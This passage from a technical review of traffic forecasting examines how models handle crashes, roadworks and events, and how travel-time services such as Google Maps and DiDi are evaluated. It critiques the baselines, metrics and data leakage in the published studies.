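A classifier avoids the trade-off because it is a separate model that estimates the probability of a jam and leaves the speed forecast unchanged. The operator chooses the warning threshold after training. Applying a fixed rule to a single speed forecast, as Yin and colleagues did, is less flexible. If that forecast is close to the median, the rule tends to warn only once a jam is more likely than not. A model that forecasts quantiles, such as Chronos-2, can also estimate the chance of a jam without new training. If its 20% quantile for a sensor is below the congestion threshold, the estimated chance of a jam there is at least 20%. These warnings depend on the accuracy of the forecast ranges, which were too narrow in transitions for the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

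### Adding traffic-flow physics

Traffic physics can limit a forecast to what vehicles can actually do. The basic rule is that vehicles don't vanish, so the number between two detectors changes only by the number that enter minus the number that leave:

N(t+1) = N(t) + vehicles in − vehicles out

A forecaster can run this rule forward as a model on its own, or train a network with a loss that penalises forecasts that break the rule. Both uses require traffic counts from the ramps as well as the main road, and a penalty based on missing or faulty counts would push the network towards wrong forecasts.

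Conservation of vehicles determines how a queue grows once it exists, but not when traffic breaks down. Mikolasek suggests drawing the time of breakdown at random from the breakdown curve. The simulation draws a time to breakdown for the current flow. If that time comes before the flow next changes, traffic breaks down then. Otherwise, the simulation draws again for the new flow.

If a constant 1,480 cars an hour reach the Czech lane drop and the single lane passes 1,300 an hour after a breakdown, the queue grows by 3 cars a minute. In a simulated morning, a breakdown after 10 minutes leaves 150 cars queuing at the end of the hour, and one after 50 minutes leaves 30. In 55% of simulated mornings, no queue forms. Running the simulation many times gives the operator a range of queue lengths and their probabilities. A speed forecast trained to minimize average error would have predicted a clear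 road for the whole hour.

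## Testing forecasts during incidents

Before an everyday jam, the flow rises towards capacity at a place that has jammed before, but a crash usually comes without warning. A forecast made at 8:00 can't account for a crash at 8:02, and forecasts made over the next several minutes often miss it too, because its effects haven't reached the sensors yet.

### What a model knows when a crash happens

If a crash at 8:02 blocks one lane of the three-lane motorway from the first section, where 4,400 vehicles arrive per hour, 3,600 vehicles per hour get past, as at the lane drop. The tail of the queue moves upstream at about 4.8 km/h. If the nearest upstream detector is 1.6 km away, the queue takes 20 minutes to reach it, and until then the detector reports normal flow at 100 km/h. The next detector downstream shows the first sign of the crash. Within a minute or so, it counts 18% fewer vehicles,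 still moving at normal speed. A model that receives only speeds therefore has no evidence of the crash until 8:22. If the crash blocks all three lanes, the tail moves at about 11 km/h and reaches the upstream detector in less than nine minutes.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* that a network trained on both ordinary and disrupted periods, with no labels to distinguish them, learns a compromise between the two. Because crashes are so rare, the compromise favours ordinary traffic. Accidents account for 0.01% of samples in the Tokyo data that Kitahara, Shirakami and colleagues (2026) used to forecast queue lengths in *CASTANET*. A network trained on absolute error learns to forecast the median outcome, which after a normal-looking hour is another normal hour. After a crash, even a perfect model would forecast the usual pattern until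 someone reported the crash or the queue reached a sensor.

A crash report alone isn't enough to forecast traffic, since many crashes barely affect it. Kitahara and colleagues plot traffic data for two accidents in Tokyo. Speed and flow dropped sharply and the queue grew quickly after the first, but nothing visibly changed after the second.

### Matching incident records to sensors

The standard datasets have no incident log, so researchers have to join traffic data with separate incident records. The largest public dataset made this way is *TraffiDent* (Gou, Li and colleagues, 2024), built from Californian records for 2022 to 2024. It covers 16,972 sensors and 1,441,904 incidents in seven classes. About 52% of the incidents are hazards, such as objects on the road.

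An incident record gives a time and a position, usually a freeway name and a postmile (the distance along the route). Gou and colleagues offer two ways to link it to sensors: choosing the nearest sensor on the same freeway, or choosing every sensor within a set distance. The nearest sensor may be just downstream of the crash, where speeds stay normal, so the first method can make a serious crash look harmless. The second includes more of the affected sensors but also many that the queue never reaches.

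Fan and colleagues used 2023 data from an earlier version of the same dataset and kept more detail. They assigned each incident to the five-minute window in which it occurred, converted its postmile to coordinates, and gave the model three numbers for every pair of incident and sensor:

- a closeness score for the straight-line distance
- a closeness score for the distance along the road
- a marker equal to 1 if the incident has the higher postmile, and 0 otherwise

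For a crash at postmile 25.50 and a sensor at 23.15, the marker is 1. On the carriageway where postmiles rise in the direction of travel, the sensor is upstream of the crash and the queue grows towards it. On the other carriageway, the sensor is downstream, but the marker is still 1. The marker is therefore useful only if the model can also infer the direction of travel.

Older benchmarks also contain incidents, though nobody labelled them at the time. *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) matched 2,777 accidents to PEMS-BAY, about 15 a day. The dataset has 17 million readings, so that is one accident per 6,100 readings, close to the Tokyo rate. Most of the accidents had only a mild effect on traffic. The researchers left out accidents in the first two miles of each freeway, where they couldn't measure the effect on traffic upstream.

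Incidents often leave only faint traces in sensor data, as an experiment by Gou and colleagues shows. They tested whether classifiers could distinguish accidents, hazards and normal traffic using two hours of speed, flow and occupancy readings from the sensor nearest to each incident, mixed with readings from ordinary periods. The best classifier was right 41.6% of the time. With three equally common classes, guessing would be right 33% of the time.

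### Higher errors after incidents, and what they mean

Gou and colleagues also trained eight neural networks on traffic flow from one part of California and scored them twice, once on the whole test set and once on forecasts made just after an incident. All eight had higher errors after incidents. For forecasts half an hour ahead, DCRNN's MAE rose from 14.84 to 16.92 vehicles, or 14%.

DCRNN's MAPE at the same horizon, however, was lower after incidents, at 11.7% compared with 14.3%. The other seven networks also had lower MAPEs after incidents at 5 and 30 minutes, though most had higher ones at 15. The lower MAPEs are probably due to incidents clustering in rush hours and on busy roads, where large flows raise MAE and lower MAPE. Some of the 14% increase in MAE would therefore exist without any incident. A fair test would compare each post-incident forecast with forecasts for the same sensor,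 hour and weekday on days without an incident.

### A comparison with the historical average

Few studies score a simple baseline on incidents at all. Kitahara and colleagues are an exception. They forecast queue lengths up to an hour ahead on 2,032 road segments in central Tokyo, using police traffic data from May to November 2022. They built five datasets covering the first three to seven months, split each by date, and averaged the results. The errors are RMSEs in metres:

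| Model | All forecasts | Forecasts at an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 47.80 | 205.76 |
| Graph WaveNet | 44.15 | 180.06 |
| QTNet (a network with queueing theory built in) | 43.57 | 192.05 |
| CASTANET | 41.83 | 160.34 |

Every network received the accident markers as an extra input. CASTANET's skill over the historical average is 12% across all forecasts and 22% at accidents, while QTNet's is 9% across all forecasts and 7% at accidents. Learned models can therefore improve more on the historical average at accidents than they do overall, but receiving accident markers doesn't guarantee it.

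CASTANET is a version of Graph WaveNet that uses the marker differently. Accidents are more common in some traffic conditions than in others, so a network that simply receives the marker may treat a queue that would have formed anyway as an effect of the accident. CASTANET first summarises the recent traffic, past accidents and road network. A second network predicts from this summary whether an accident is happening now, and training pushes the summary towards one that makes these predictions no better than chance. The model then adds the current accident marker and forecasts the queue. When the researchers replaced the training against the second network with a simpler reweighting of the training samples, the accident error rose from 160 to 178 metres.

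The accident scores are noisy. Their standard deviation across the five datasets was 42 metres for the historical average and 26 for CASTANET, which is large compared with the 45-metre gap between the two methods. Part of that spread affects both methods alike because the test periods differ, so a paired comparison would show how reliable the gap is. The historical average also ignores any existing queue, and adding a regression on recent deviations from that average would make a stronger baseline. Kitahara and colleagues tested two linear regressions, but their overall errors were above 170 metres, more than three times the historical average's, which suggests that those regressions were poorly fitted, not that regression can't do better.

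Overall RMSE barely reflects how well a model forecasts traffic during accidents. Accident forecasts make up 0.01% of samples and contribute about 0.15% of CASTANET's total squared error, so forecasting them all perfectly would lower its overall RMSE by less than 0.1%.

### ConFormer: changing the calculation after a crash

ConFormer, the attention network whose three-hour forecasts appeared earlier, was one of two incident models presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026. Wang and colleagues combined Tokyo expressway speeds on 1,843 road links from October to December 2021 with official records of accidents and traffic restrictions. For San Diego and the Bay Area, they added accidents from a US database to the 2019 traffic flows in LargeST.

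Most attention networks rescale their internal values at each layer by subtracting the mean μ, dividing by the standard deviation σ, and then applying a scale γ and a shift β:

γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

In an ordinary network, γ and β stay fixed after training. ConFormer recalculates them for each sensor from current traffic, the time, and any accidents or restrictions, including those at sensors a few links away. Suppose an internal value is −1.5 after the first two operations. With γ = 1 and β = 0, it stays at −1.5. If a nearby accident changes γ to 1.4 and β to −0.3, the value becomes −2.4, so the same slowdown has a larger effect on the forecast.

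The table gives the MAE, in units of speed for Tokyo and in vehicles for California.

| | Normal | Accidents | Accidents, without accident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 6.37 | 8.98 | 10.97 |
| San Diego | 16.75 | 22.36 | 23.27 |
| Bay Area | 19.82 | 26.95 | 28.17 |

Even with accident data, forecast errors during accidents are 33% to 41% higher than in normal conditions. Adding the data lowered errors during accidents by 18% in Tokyo but only by about 4% in the two Californian regions. This difference could be because Tokyo has official accident records, or because the target there is speed, which changes far more than flow when a road jams.

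All three figures in the "normal" column equal the averages over every test period that Wang and colleagues list in a separate table. The column may be mislabelled and cover all periods, or the label may be correct and accidents too rare to change the average at two decimal places. For the Bay Area, the second explanation requires accidents to make up less than about 0.15% of the scored readings, which fits the rates in Tokyo and on PEMS-BAY. Either way, the column is a good guide to ordinary conditions.

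ConFormer's gain in California comes more from how it rescales its values than from the accident reports. In San Diego, a version with accident data and ordinary fixed scaling had an accident error of 23.49, slightly worse than the 23.27 of the version with adjustable scaling and no accident data. The two versions ranked the same way in the Bay Area.

The accident scores cover only versions of ConFormer. For rivals such as STAEformer, Wang and colleagues give a plot of the spread of forecasts during Tokyo accidents and a few individual cases. In two of those cases, ConFormer's forecasts followed a sudden fall in speed and the others did not. The averages over all periods include rivals, but the Tokyo calculation showed that accidents barely affect those averages. These results therefore don't measure how much better ConFormer forecasts after a crash than another network or a historical average.

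### IGSTGNN: attention and decay

IGSTGNN, by Fan and colleagues, was the other incident model at KDD. It forecasts flow for the next hour in three Californian counties. The researchers assume that the past hour of readings already reflects earlier incidents, so the only incidents they give the model are those that have just occurred. The errors below are MAEs in vehicles, averaged over the hour.

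| Model | Alameda | Contra Costa | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 19.06 | 19.15 | 20.51 |
| DCRNN | 15.78 | 16.17 | 16.11 |
| Best rival | 13.45 | 14.09 | 13.82 |
| IGSTGNN | 12.69 | 13.43 | 13.13 |

IGSTGNN's error is 5% to 6% below that of the best competing network, which differs by county. Its skill over persistence is 33% in Alameda, but persistence is a weak baseline for forecasts an hour ahead, and the comparison doesn't include a weekly average as a baseline. The scores also cover all the sensors in a county, most of which are far from any one incident.

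The first of the model's two special steps uses attention to set how much each new incident affects each sensor. The sensor's current state is the query and the incidents supply the keys and values, as in the attention networks described earlier. The model blocks incident-sensor pairs with no road connection, then adjusts the weights using the distances and the sensor's fixed attributes. The weighted sum goes into the sensor's state before the graph network runs.

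The weights at each sensor add up to 1 across the incidents, so a single incident gets a weight of 1 at every sensor, near or far. Alameda had 14,687 incidents in 2023, or about one for every seven five-minute windows, so most windows with a new incident have just one. If the code follows the printed formulas, the attention step usually can't give a crash more influence on a sensor 1 km away than on one 10 km away.

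**Decay.** The second step does use distance in all cases. It calculates an effect for each sensor from the incident, the sensor's attributes and their relative positions. It then adds this effect to the forecast for step τ, multiplied by a weight that shrinks with time:

ω = exp(−τ²/(2σ²))

Fan and colleagues set σ to 1.0, which gives weights of 0.61 at the first step, 0.14 at the second and 0.01 at the third. From the fourth step, 20 minutes ahead, the weights are practically zero.

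The researchers credit the decay step for IGSTGNN's lead at long horizons, such as its 4.1% advantage in Orange County an hour ahead. With σ = 1.0, the step adds nothing directly to an hour-ahead forecast, so the lead there must come from elsewhere, perhaps the rest of the network or an indirect effect of the step on training. Alternatively, the code may measure time in different units from the formula. With σ = 6 steps, the weight would be 0.88 at 15 minutes and 0.14 at an hour, which would fit the researchers' explanation. Removing the decay step raised the average error over the hour by 4% in Alameda and by about 1% in the other two counties, but that average doesn't show which horizons the step improves.

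The shape of the curve is also doubtful. On this curve, an incident's effect is largest immediately and shrinks at every later step. In the motorway example, the detector 1.6 km upstream shows no change for 20 minutes, and its readings get worse after that. A curve that rises before it falls, and rises later for sensors further away, would match a growing queue better.

Part of IGSTGNN's lead comes from using incident data that its rivals don't receive. In a separate test on Alameda, Fan and colleagues gave incident data to two strong rivals, DSTAGNN and D²STGNN. For each type of incident, the table compares IGSTGNN's MAE with that of the better rival, which was D²STGNN for vehicle breakdowns and DSTAGNN for all other types.

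| Incident type | Better rival | IGSTGNN | IGSTGNN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 9.36 | 8.50 | 9% |
| Vehicle breakdown | 12.94 | 12.40 | 4% |
| Police activity | 15.62 | 15.11 | 3% |
| Accident | 13.52 | 13.22 | 2% |
| Hazard | 13.02 | 12.82 | 1.5% |
| Other | 14.47 | 14.25 | 1.5% |

IGSTGNN's leads for accidents and hazards are small enough that they could come from chance in training, and the scores are reported without their spread across runs. Incident data seems to help, but the evidence that IGSTGNN's way of using it is better is much weaker.

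### Simulated crashes in Nashville

A simulator can show how traffic would have moved without a crash, which real traffic records can't. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* by Saroj, Myers and Niu (2026) uses a simulated Nashville road network with 1,037 junctions. The researchers simulated the same morning with and without a stopped vehicle blocking a lane, using the same random seed so that both runs had the same vehicles making the same trips. *Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Incidents and Congestion with Implications for Sustainable Traffic Control* pairs simulated crashes on New York's Broadway with crash-free runs in the same way.

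The Nashville model is a small STGCN. It receives 15 minutes of vehicle counts from the 129 junctions with signals, plus a marker for whether a blockage is active anywhere in the network. It forecasts travel times on 12 routes for vehicles leaving 5 to 15 minutes later. The researchers trained it on 80 normal runs and 360 runs with blockages, which covered 12 locations and lasted 30, 40 or 50 minutes. Its total error as a share of total travel time, the same measure as WAPE, was:

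- 9.67% on the whole test set
- 6.45% while a blockage was active
- 13.62% for blockages at 30 locations that were not in the training data

Saroj and colleagues point out that the percentage error is lower during incidents, at 6.45%, because trips take longer. The error in seconds is no smaller. For example, an error of 110 seconds is 10% of an 1,100-second trip but 6.5% of a 1,700-second one. The average error was two minutes on the route each blockage affected.

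At most of the new locations the error was between 7% and 9%, but a few were far worse, and one reached 64%. The model has to infer the location of the blockage from the counts, which may explain the failures. The gap between 6.45% and 13.62% may also be partly due to how the researchers split the main data. They assigned overlapping 15-minute windows to training and test at random, and neighbouring windows share 14 of their 15 minutes. This is the leak described under splitting by date, and the researchers acknowledge that it makes the main scores look better. It doesn't affect the scores at the new locations, which came from separate simulations.

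The study has no simple baseline, but its 80 normal runs suggest how well one would do. Across these runs, travel time on a given route at a given minute differed from its average by 79 seconds, or 7.4%, so a forecaster who looked up that average would be wrong by about 79 seconds. A version of the model trained only on normal runs was wrong by 110 seconds on its test data. Saroj and colleagues treat the 79 seconds as a reference scale and warn that the two numbers aren't calculated the same way. Still, the model is probably less accurate than a historical average on normal mornings. During blockages it would probably be more accurate, because its forecasts rose well above the usual travel time in all 12 plotted cases. The paired runs would make that easy to check.

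Every blockage began at 8:15 in a simulated rush hour, so these results also say little about a crash at noon or at night.

### Irregular days without incident labels

*SIMBAD* approaches disruptions without any incident records. It compares the last hour at each sensor with the same hour one day, one week and two weeks earlier, adding up the absolute differences. From these it estimates how much the coming hour will differ from each past day, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then does two things with the history:

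1. It averages the three past days, giving more weight to those it expects to be similar. With estimated distances of 0.6 for yesterday, 0.2 for last week and 0.4 for two weeks ago, the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.
2. It multiplies that average by a mask between 0 and 1. The mask is close to 0 when today looks unlike all three days or the estimate is uncertain, and the model then relies on the last hour of readings.

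The printed formula for the first step multiplies each distance by the confidence in it, so an uncertain past day gets a shorter distance and more weight, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The mask in the second step does work in the intended direction.

The researchers tested SIMBAD on the four PEMS flow datasets by grouping forecasts according to how far the true traffic differed from the week before, then plotting the error of five models for each group. SIMBAD's error rose less than the others' as traffic became more irregular. In the paper's worked examples, LHMformer, a competing model that relies on the previous day's traffic, predicted an evening peak the same size as the previous day's when the actual peak was different. Removing SIMBAD's mask raised its average error by 2.5% on PEMS04 and 8% on PEMS03.

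"Irregular" here means different from the week before, which covers much more than crashes. The PEMS04 test period includes Presidents' Day, Monday 19 February 2018, which counts as irregular because the previous Monday was an ordinary working day. Monday 26 February was an ordinary working day, but it also counts as irregular because the previous Monday was a holiday. A model can do well on 26 February just by looking back more than one week. A good score on irregular periods is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts the hour after a crash, when readings from nearby sensors may still match last week's.

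### Reporting delay

A live forecasting system can use an incident record only after receiving it. Suppose a crash happens at 8:02, a driver calls at 8:05, and the record reaches the system at 8:08. If a test files the crash under the 8:00 to 8:05 window, its 8:05 forecast uses information that no live system would have had. The first live forecast that could use the record would be the one at 8:10.

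Fan and colleagues align incidents by the time they occurred, and the Nashville model's marker switches on when the lane closes. Saroj and colleagues explicitly assume that someone has already detected the incident when the forecast is requested. In IGSTGNN, a short reporting delay could remove most of the benefit of the decay step, because the first five minutes carry 80% of its total weight. Researchers could avoid this mismatch by training on the time an incident was reported instead of the time it occurred.

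An incident record may also include details that weren't known when the incident began. Fan and colleagues' model also receives a description of each incident, such as "1141 En Route", a code for an injury crash that needs an ambulance. Someone has to assess the crash before that description can exist. The Tokyo records in the ConFormer study classify accidents by severity, including whether anyone died, which may become clear only hours later. A model given the final record from the first minute will look more accurate in testing than it would be in service.

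Kitahara and colleagues' data are weak evidence that delays in registering accidents matter. They trained a network to estimate from past traffic and earlier accidents whether a road segment had an accident at that moment. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This may be entirely because accidents are more likely in certain conditions, but the result would be the same if traffic had already slowed by the time police registered the accident.

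The PEMS-BAY accidents in *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models* come with the California Highway Patrol's time-stamped log messages. A tester could get better evidence by replaying the log and giving each forecast only the messages that had arrived by the time it was made.

### Unknown duration

Even a prompt report omits the time the lanes will reopen, which is the most important fact for an hour-ahead forecast. In the motorway example, the queue grows by 800 vehicles an hour while one lane is shut. Once it reopens, the three lanes discharge about 5,400 vehicles an hour, allowing for a 10% capacity drop, and the queue shrinks by 1,000 an hour.

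| Lane reopens after | Longest queue | Queue gone after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 400 vehicles | 54 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 1,200 vehicles | 162 minutes |

Ten minutes after the crash, the two cases look identical. An hour later, the road is clear in the first case and 933 vehicles are queuing in the second, so no single forecast can be close to both outcomes.

Gou and colleagues found that most incidents in their data are short, with 95% over within two hours, but a few last very long. A forecast of the typical duration will therefore be right about most incidents and badly wrong about the ones that cause the longest queues. A range of outcomes, as in the simulated mornings at the Czech roadworks, would reflect this uncertainty better. The Nashville test largely avoids the problem because its blockages last at least 30 minutes and it forecasts no more than 15 minutes ahead.

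### Roadworks, weather and events

Roadworks should be easier to forecast than crashes, since agencies schedule most of them and know when they will end. They can also cause far more delay than crashes, as they did in Wisconsin in 2024. The best evidence comes from ConFormer's Tokyo data, which record lane restrictions and closures. During restrictions, ConFormer's MAE was 9.18 with the restriction data and 10.64, or 16% higher, without it. However, the model receives restriction data only for the past hour. If a restriction runs from 13:00 to 20:00, the model has no data at 19:30 showing that the lanes are about to reopen, although the agency knows they are. Adding the planned end time would be a simple improvement.

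In Fan and colleagues' table of errors by incident type, errors are lowest for weather, probably because traffic was lighter during those records. IGSTGNN's lead is also largest there, at 9%. The records give fog or rain a single position on a road, as they would a crash, although a storm can cover a whole county. Rain also affects traffic indirectly, through accidents. Gou and colleagues found that accidents in four Californian districts were more likely in rain than in dry conditions, but that heavier rain made little further difference. Any incident model described here that uses weather relies on records of weather that has already arrived. A weather forecast would give it several hours' notice.

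The evidence is weakest for large events such as concerts and football matches. None of Fan and colleagues' six incident types covers them, and Kitahara and colleagues count only accidents. Holidays are handled slightly better, since IGSTGNN includes a marker for them and Rodrigues's historical average treats them as Sundays.

Events can also spoil later forecasts. Suppose a match adds 130 vehicles per five minutes to a road on one Saturday evening. A baseline that repeats last week's reading does not predict the extra traffic, then forecasts 130 vehicles too many the following Saturday. An average over 13 weeks also fails to predict it, but is only 10 too high a week later. SIMBAD's mask is meant to prevent the error a week later, but it can only react to differences that have already appeared, and an hour before the time last week's match ended, this Saturday's traffic may look much the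 same as last Saturday's. An events calendar would solve both problems, and pre-trained models such as Chronos-2 can accept one as an input, but none of these studies tested this.

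## Checking a forecast in service

Almost every score so far comes from stored records or a simulator. A live forecast has to use whatever readings have arrived, and drivers may change their plans because of it. The best public evidence about live forecasts comes from companies that predict travel times, because they can compare each estimate with how long the trip took. Road agencies publish much less.

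### How Google Maps forecasts a trip

In *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021) describe the network behind the service's arrival times. They group the roads on common routes into *supersegments*, chains of about 20 road segments, each averaging 50 to 100 metres long. Each segment is a point in the graph, linked to the next. The inputs include recent speeds on each segment in two-minute windows and the usual speeds for that time of the week, averaged over 17 weeks. The usual speeds cover the next 56 minutes as well as the recent past, so the network has information about the weekly cycle that many research models lack.

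A separately trained model for each of five horizons forecasts how long a driver will take to cross a supersegment after entering it now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. The service estimates a whole trip one supersegment at a time. Suppose the first takes 12 minutes, so the driver enters the second between the 10-minute and 20-minute horizons. If the forecasts for those horizons are 300 and 360 seconds, interpolation gives 312 seconds, and the driver reaches the third supersegment after 17 minutes and 12 seconds.

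Computing forecasts for every request would be too slow, so the service looks up stored ones for about a million supersegments. Refreshing them every two minutes instead of every 15 seconds did not measurably reduce accuracy. The supersegments cover most motorways and main roads. On quieter streets, simpler models forecast each segment separately.

The main obstacle to launch was that models saved at different points in training gave different arrival times. Lange and Perez (2020), in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks*, trace the instability mainly to training batches that mixed graphs of two segments with graphs of more than 100. Two changes reduced it. The first, MetaGradients, adjusts the size of the training steps as training proceeds, by calculating how a different step size would have changed the error on the next examples. The second is to use a running average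 of the weights in the live service:

θ_average = 0.99 × θ_average + 0.01 × θ

One unusual training step then has only a small effect on the forecasts that drivers receive.

For one week in January 2021, Derrow-Pinion and colleagues compared live forecasts with actual travel times in four cities. The errors are RMSEs in seconds:

| City | Sum of current speeds | Sum of usual speeds | Network without links | Graph network |
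|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 130.1 | 154.8 | 119.8 | 118.6 |
| Los Angeles | 154.2 | 171.3 | 139.0 | 138.1 |
| Tokyo | 211.9 | 250.3 | 182.7 | 182.0 |
| Singapore | 127.5 | 138.6 | 109.4 | 108.8 |

The graph network's error is 9% to 15% lower than the error from adding up travel times at current speeds, but less than 1% lower than that of a network that ignores how the segments connect. Part of both networks' lead over the two simple methods may come from fallback models for segments with missing data, which the simple methods lacked. The table doesn't include the linear regressions that Google Maps previously used.

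### What the headline figures leave out

The company's best-known result uses a different measure, the *negative ETA outcome*, which is a trip whose actual duration differs from the estimate by more than a threshold. The graph network cut these outcomes by more than 40% in cities like Sydney, relative to the previous system. Lange and Perez list cuts of 51% in Taichung, 43% in Sydney and 37% in Osaka. They also say the estimates were already "consistently accurate for over 97% of trips" before the new network, a figure Google repeated in its own 2020 post.

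None of these publications defines "accurate" or gives the tolerance used. A figure of 97% would be impressive with a tolerance of two minutes, but easy to achieve on short trips with a tolerance of 20 minutes. Readers also can't tell whether the tolerance grows with trip length, or how many trips were on empty roads.

A large percentage cut in rare failures can come from a much smaller percentage cut in the typical error. If errors followed a normal distribution and 3% of trips fell outside the tolerance, reducing the typical error by 9% would lower that share to about 1.7%, a 43% cut. Extreme delays are more common on real trips than under a normal distribution, so the cut in failures would probably be smaller.

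### Later company tests

Google's more recent results have the same weakness. Ahmadian (2025), in *How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps*, reports a 75% improvement in accuracy for drivers who use a new carpool-lane option, but doesn't give the error in minutes. Google had to infer from speed and position which past trips used carpool lanes, and tested its method on trips that clearly did or did not.

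The ride-hailing company DiDi has published far more. Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DSETA*, randomly assigned live trip requests in three Chinese cities to the existing system or to a new one that retrains every hour. The test ran from 28 April to 11 May 2025 and included a six-day holiday. These are the MAEs in seconds:

| City | Ordinary days, old | Ordinary days, new | Holiday, old | Holiday, new |
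|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 136.8 | 134.6 | 167.6 | 147.4 |
| Wuhan | 121.7 | 121.7 | 143.4 | 141.1 |
| Xi'an | 122.4 | 121.0 | 145.4 | 139.9 |

Over the whole test, the error fell by 6.6% in Beijing, 0.7% in Wuhan and 2.4% in Xi'an. Most of Beijing's gain came on the holiday, when the new system's error was 12% lower, compared with 1.6% on ordinary days. Holidays made up 43% of the test. If they made up 8% of the year, the same daily results would give an overall gain of about 2.6%.

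Lyu and colleagues call an estimate a *bad case* if it is wrong by more than 300 seconds and by more than 20% of the actual trip time. In Beijing, bad cases fell from 6.2% to 5.4% of trips on ordinary days and from 8.2% to 7.1% on the holiday. Comparing these rates with Google's 97% would require knowing Google's definition.

Another DiDi system, described in *MixTTE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026), gained about as much by adding a model of the surrounding road network to the company's existing estimator. In one-week live tests in two unnamed cities, the MAE fell from 116.7 to 113.4 seconds (about 3%) in one and from 87.8 to 86.7 seconds (about 1%) in the other.

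The gains over a simple method are much larger. In tests on stored trips, Jiang and colleagues compared MixTTE with a sum of the usual travel times on each link of the route. MixTTE's error was 28% lower in Beijing, 51% lower in Nanjing and 45% lower in Suzhou. However, this sum does not account for current traffic. The Google Maps comparison suggests that a baseline that uses current speeds is stronger for most trips, but neither DiDi study includes one.

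Delivery companies run similar tests. *UME* (2026) reports a 20-day trial on the Keeta delivery platform, in which the new system's MAE was 15% lower in a newly launched city and 6% lower in established ones. The paper gives only relative results, and delivery times depend on more than traffic.

### Independent checks of navigation estimates

Outside researchers rarely have trip records to check a navigation service's estimates against. One exception is *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), which compared estimates from Google's route service with recorded ambulance trips in Skåne, southern Sweden. On routine trips, which took 39 minutes on average, the estimates had an MAE of 10.1 minutes. They were generally too long, with trips taking about 87% of the estimated time. A neural network trained on the ambulance records had an MAE of 4.8 minutes.

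This comparison with ambulance trips is weak evidence about how accurate Google Maps is for ordinary drivers. The trips took place in 2020 and 2021, partly during the pandemic, but the researchers requested the estimates later, for the same hour and weekday. They had only the names of the start and end areas, so the estimated route could begin or end some distance from the real one. Even a routine ambulance trip may differ from a car journey. The errors on emergency trips (26.8 minutes) are even less relevant, because those ambulances drove with lights and sirens.

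Many other studies treat the navigation estimate as the correct answer. *Travel Time Prediction from Sparse Open Data* (2026) presents a model for Los Angeles with an MAE of 75 seconds against Google's travel times, so the score doesn't show any error in those times. Bastarianto, Hancock and Ilahi (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, note that researchers increasingly use navigation services as "ground truth" and that the services' figures differ from reported travel. Surveys can't establish whether the estimates are correct either, because perceived time may differ from measured time. Peer, Tomori and colleagues (2025), in *The potential impact of Google Maps on mode choices*, found that people in Vienna perceived trips as 2% to 11% longer than the app's times.

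None of these studies ran a convincing check, which would mean requesting an estimate at departure, timing that trip, and repeating this for thousands of trips at different hours.

### Forecasts used by road agencies

Singapore was an early adopter of short-term traffic forecasting. IBM (2007) announced that its pilot in the city's business district had forecast flows 10, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead, with results "well above" a target of 85% accuracy. Scientific American's *Predictive Modeling Warns Drivers One Hour before Jams Occur* reports accuracy of 85% to 93% for volume and 87% to 95% for speed at 500 locations. But OneShift's *LTA Employs Innovation in Traffic Forecasting* (2008) put the tool's accuracy at "up to 85%" for forecasts only 10 minutes ahead, which is hard to reconcile with IBM's announcement.

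The reports don't explain how IBM calculated accuracy or compare the tool with a baseline. If accuracy means 100% minus the average percentage error, 85% is a low target. Persistence 15 minutes ahead had an average error of about 10% of the mean flow on the M25, as described earlier, so it would score roughly 90% on a similar scale. City streets are harder to forecast than motorways, but without a baseline readers can't tell how much the Singapore tool added. The same applies to another IBM test, for which eeNews Europe's *Prediction tool reduces traffic stalls* reports 94% accuracy for speed and 87% for density over 30 minutes.

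Some agencies use forecasts to choose between responses to an incident. *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* (Dion and Skabardonis, 2015) describes a system that simulates individual vehicles on the motorway and nearby streets for the next 60 minutes, in steps of 15 minutes. It starts from the usual pattern of trips for one of 11 types of day, such as a Friday, a rainy weekday or Christmas. If live counts don't match that pattern, the system uses the counts for the first 15 minutes and scales the usual pattern for the remaining 45. The method is similar to a historical average corrected for today's traffic, but it uses simulation.

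The system repeats the simulation every five minutes, but updating the pattern of trips takes about 15 minutes. A simulation at 8:10 therefore uses a pattern that the system began estimating at 7:45. Operators can give less weight to later parts of the hour.

For each possible response, the simulation calculates the change in travellers' total delay compared with doing nothing. In one example, an incident was expected to block four lanes for three hours. The best of five plans reduced delay by 0.29%, and two others increased it by 5.2% and 3.9%. The forecast can probably help operators avoid the two bad plans. The 0.29% gain is too small to trust without knowing how far simulated delays usually differ from real ones, although errors that affect every plan equally would partly cancel out.

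Dion and Skabardonis write that the system compares its forecasts with live data to check that they are within a reasonable range. That check can catch a broken simulation, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming a usual day's traffic. The evidence of benefits also comes from simulations. Dion and Skabardonis report that these consistently showed benefits above the cost of deployment, and USDOT's *Agencies that manage multimodal transportation corridors can use AMS methodology* (2018) describes a later assessment that also used simulation to estimate the effects.

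Recent claims from cities are usually about traffic speeds. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), an article on how AI eases congestion in Shanghai, reports that a traffic-light control system raised average speeds by 4.1% at more than 1,200 junctions, 14.3% on 15 major road sections and 12% in five central areas. Around one hospital, speeds rose by 13.2% even though traffic grew by 14.9%.

Those figures don't measure forecasting. The article gives no forecast error, horizon or comparison period. The system also coordinates neighbouring lights and suggests changes to lanes, either of which could raise speeds without any forecast. Weather, school holidays or other roadworks could also explain part of the difference before and after installation. Comparing the results with those from similar junctions that kept their old signals over the same weeks would separate the effects of such outside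 factors from the system's own.

### Better forecasts and worse queues

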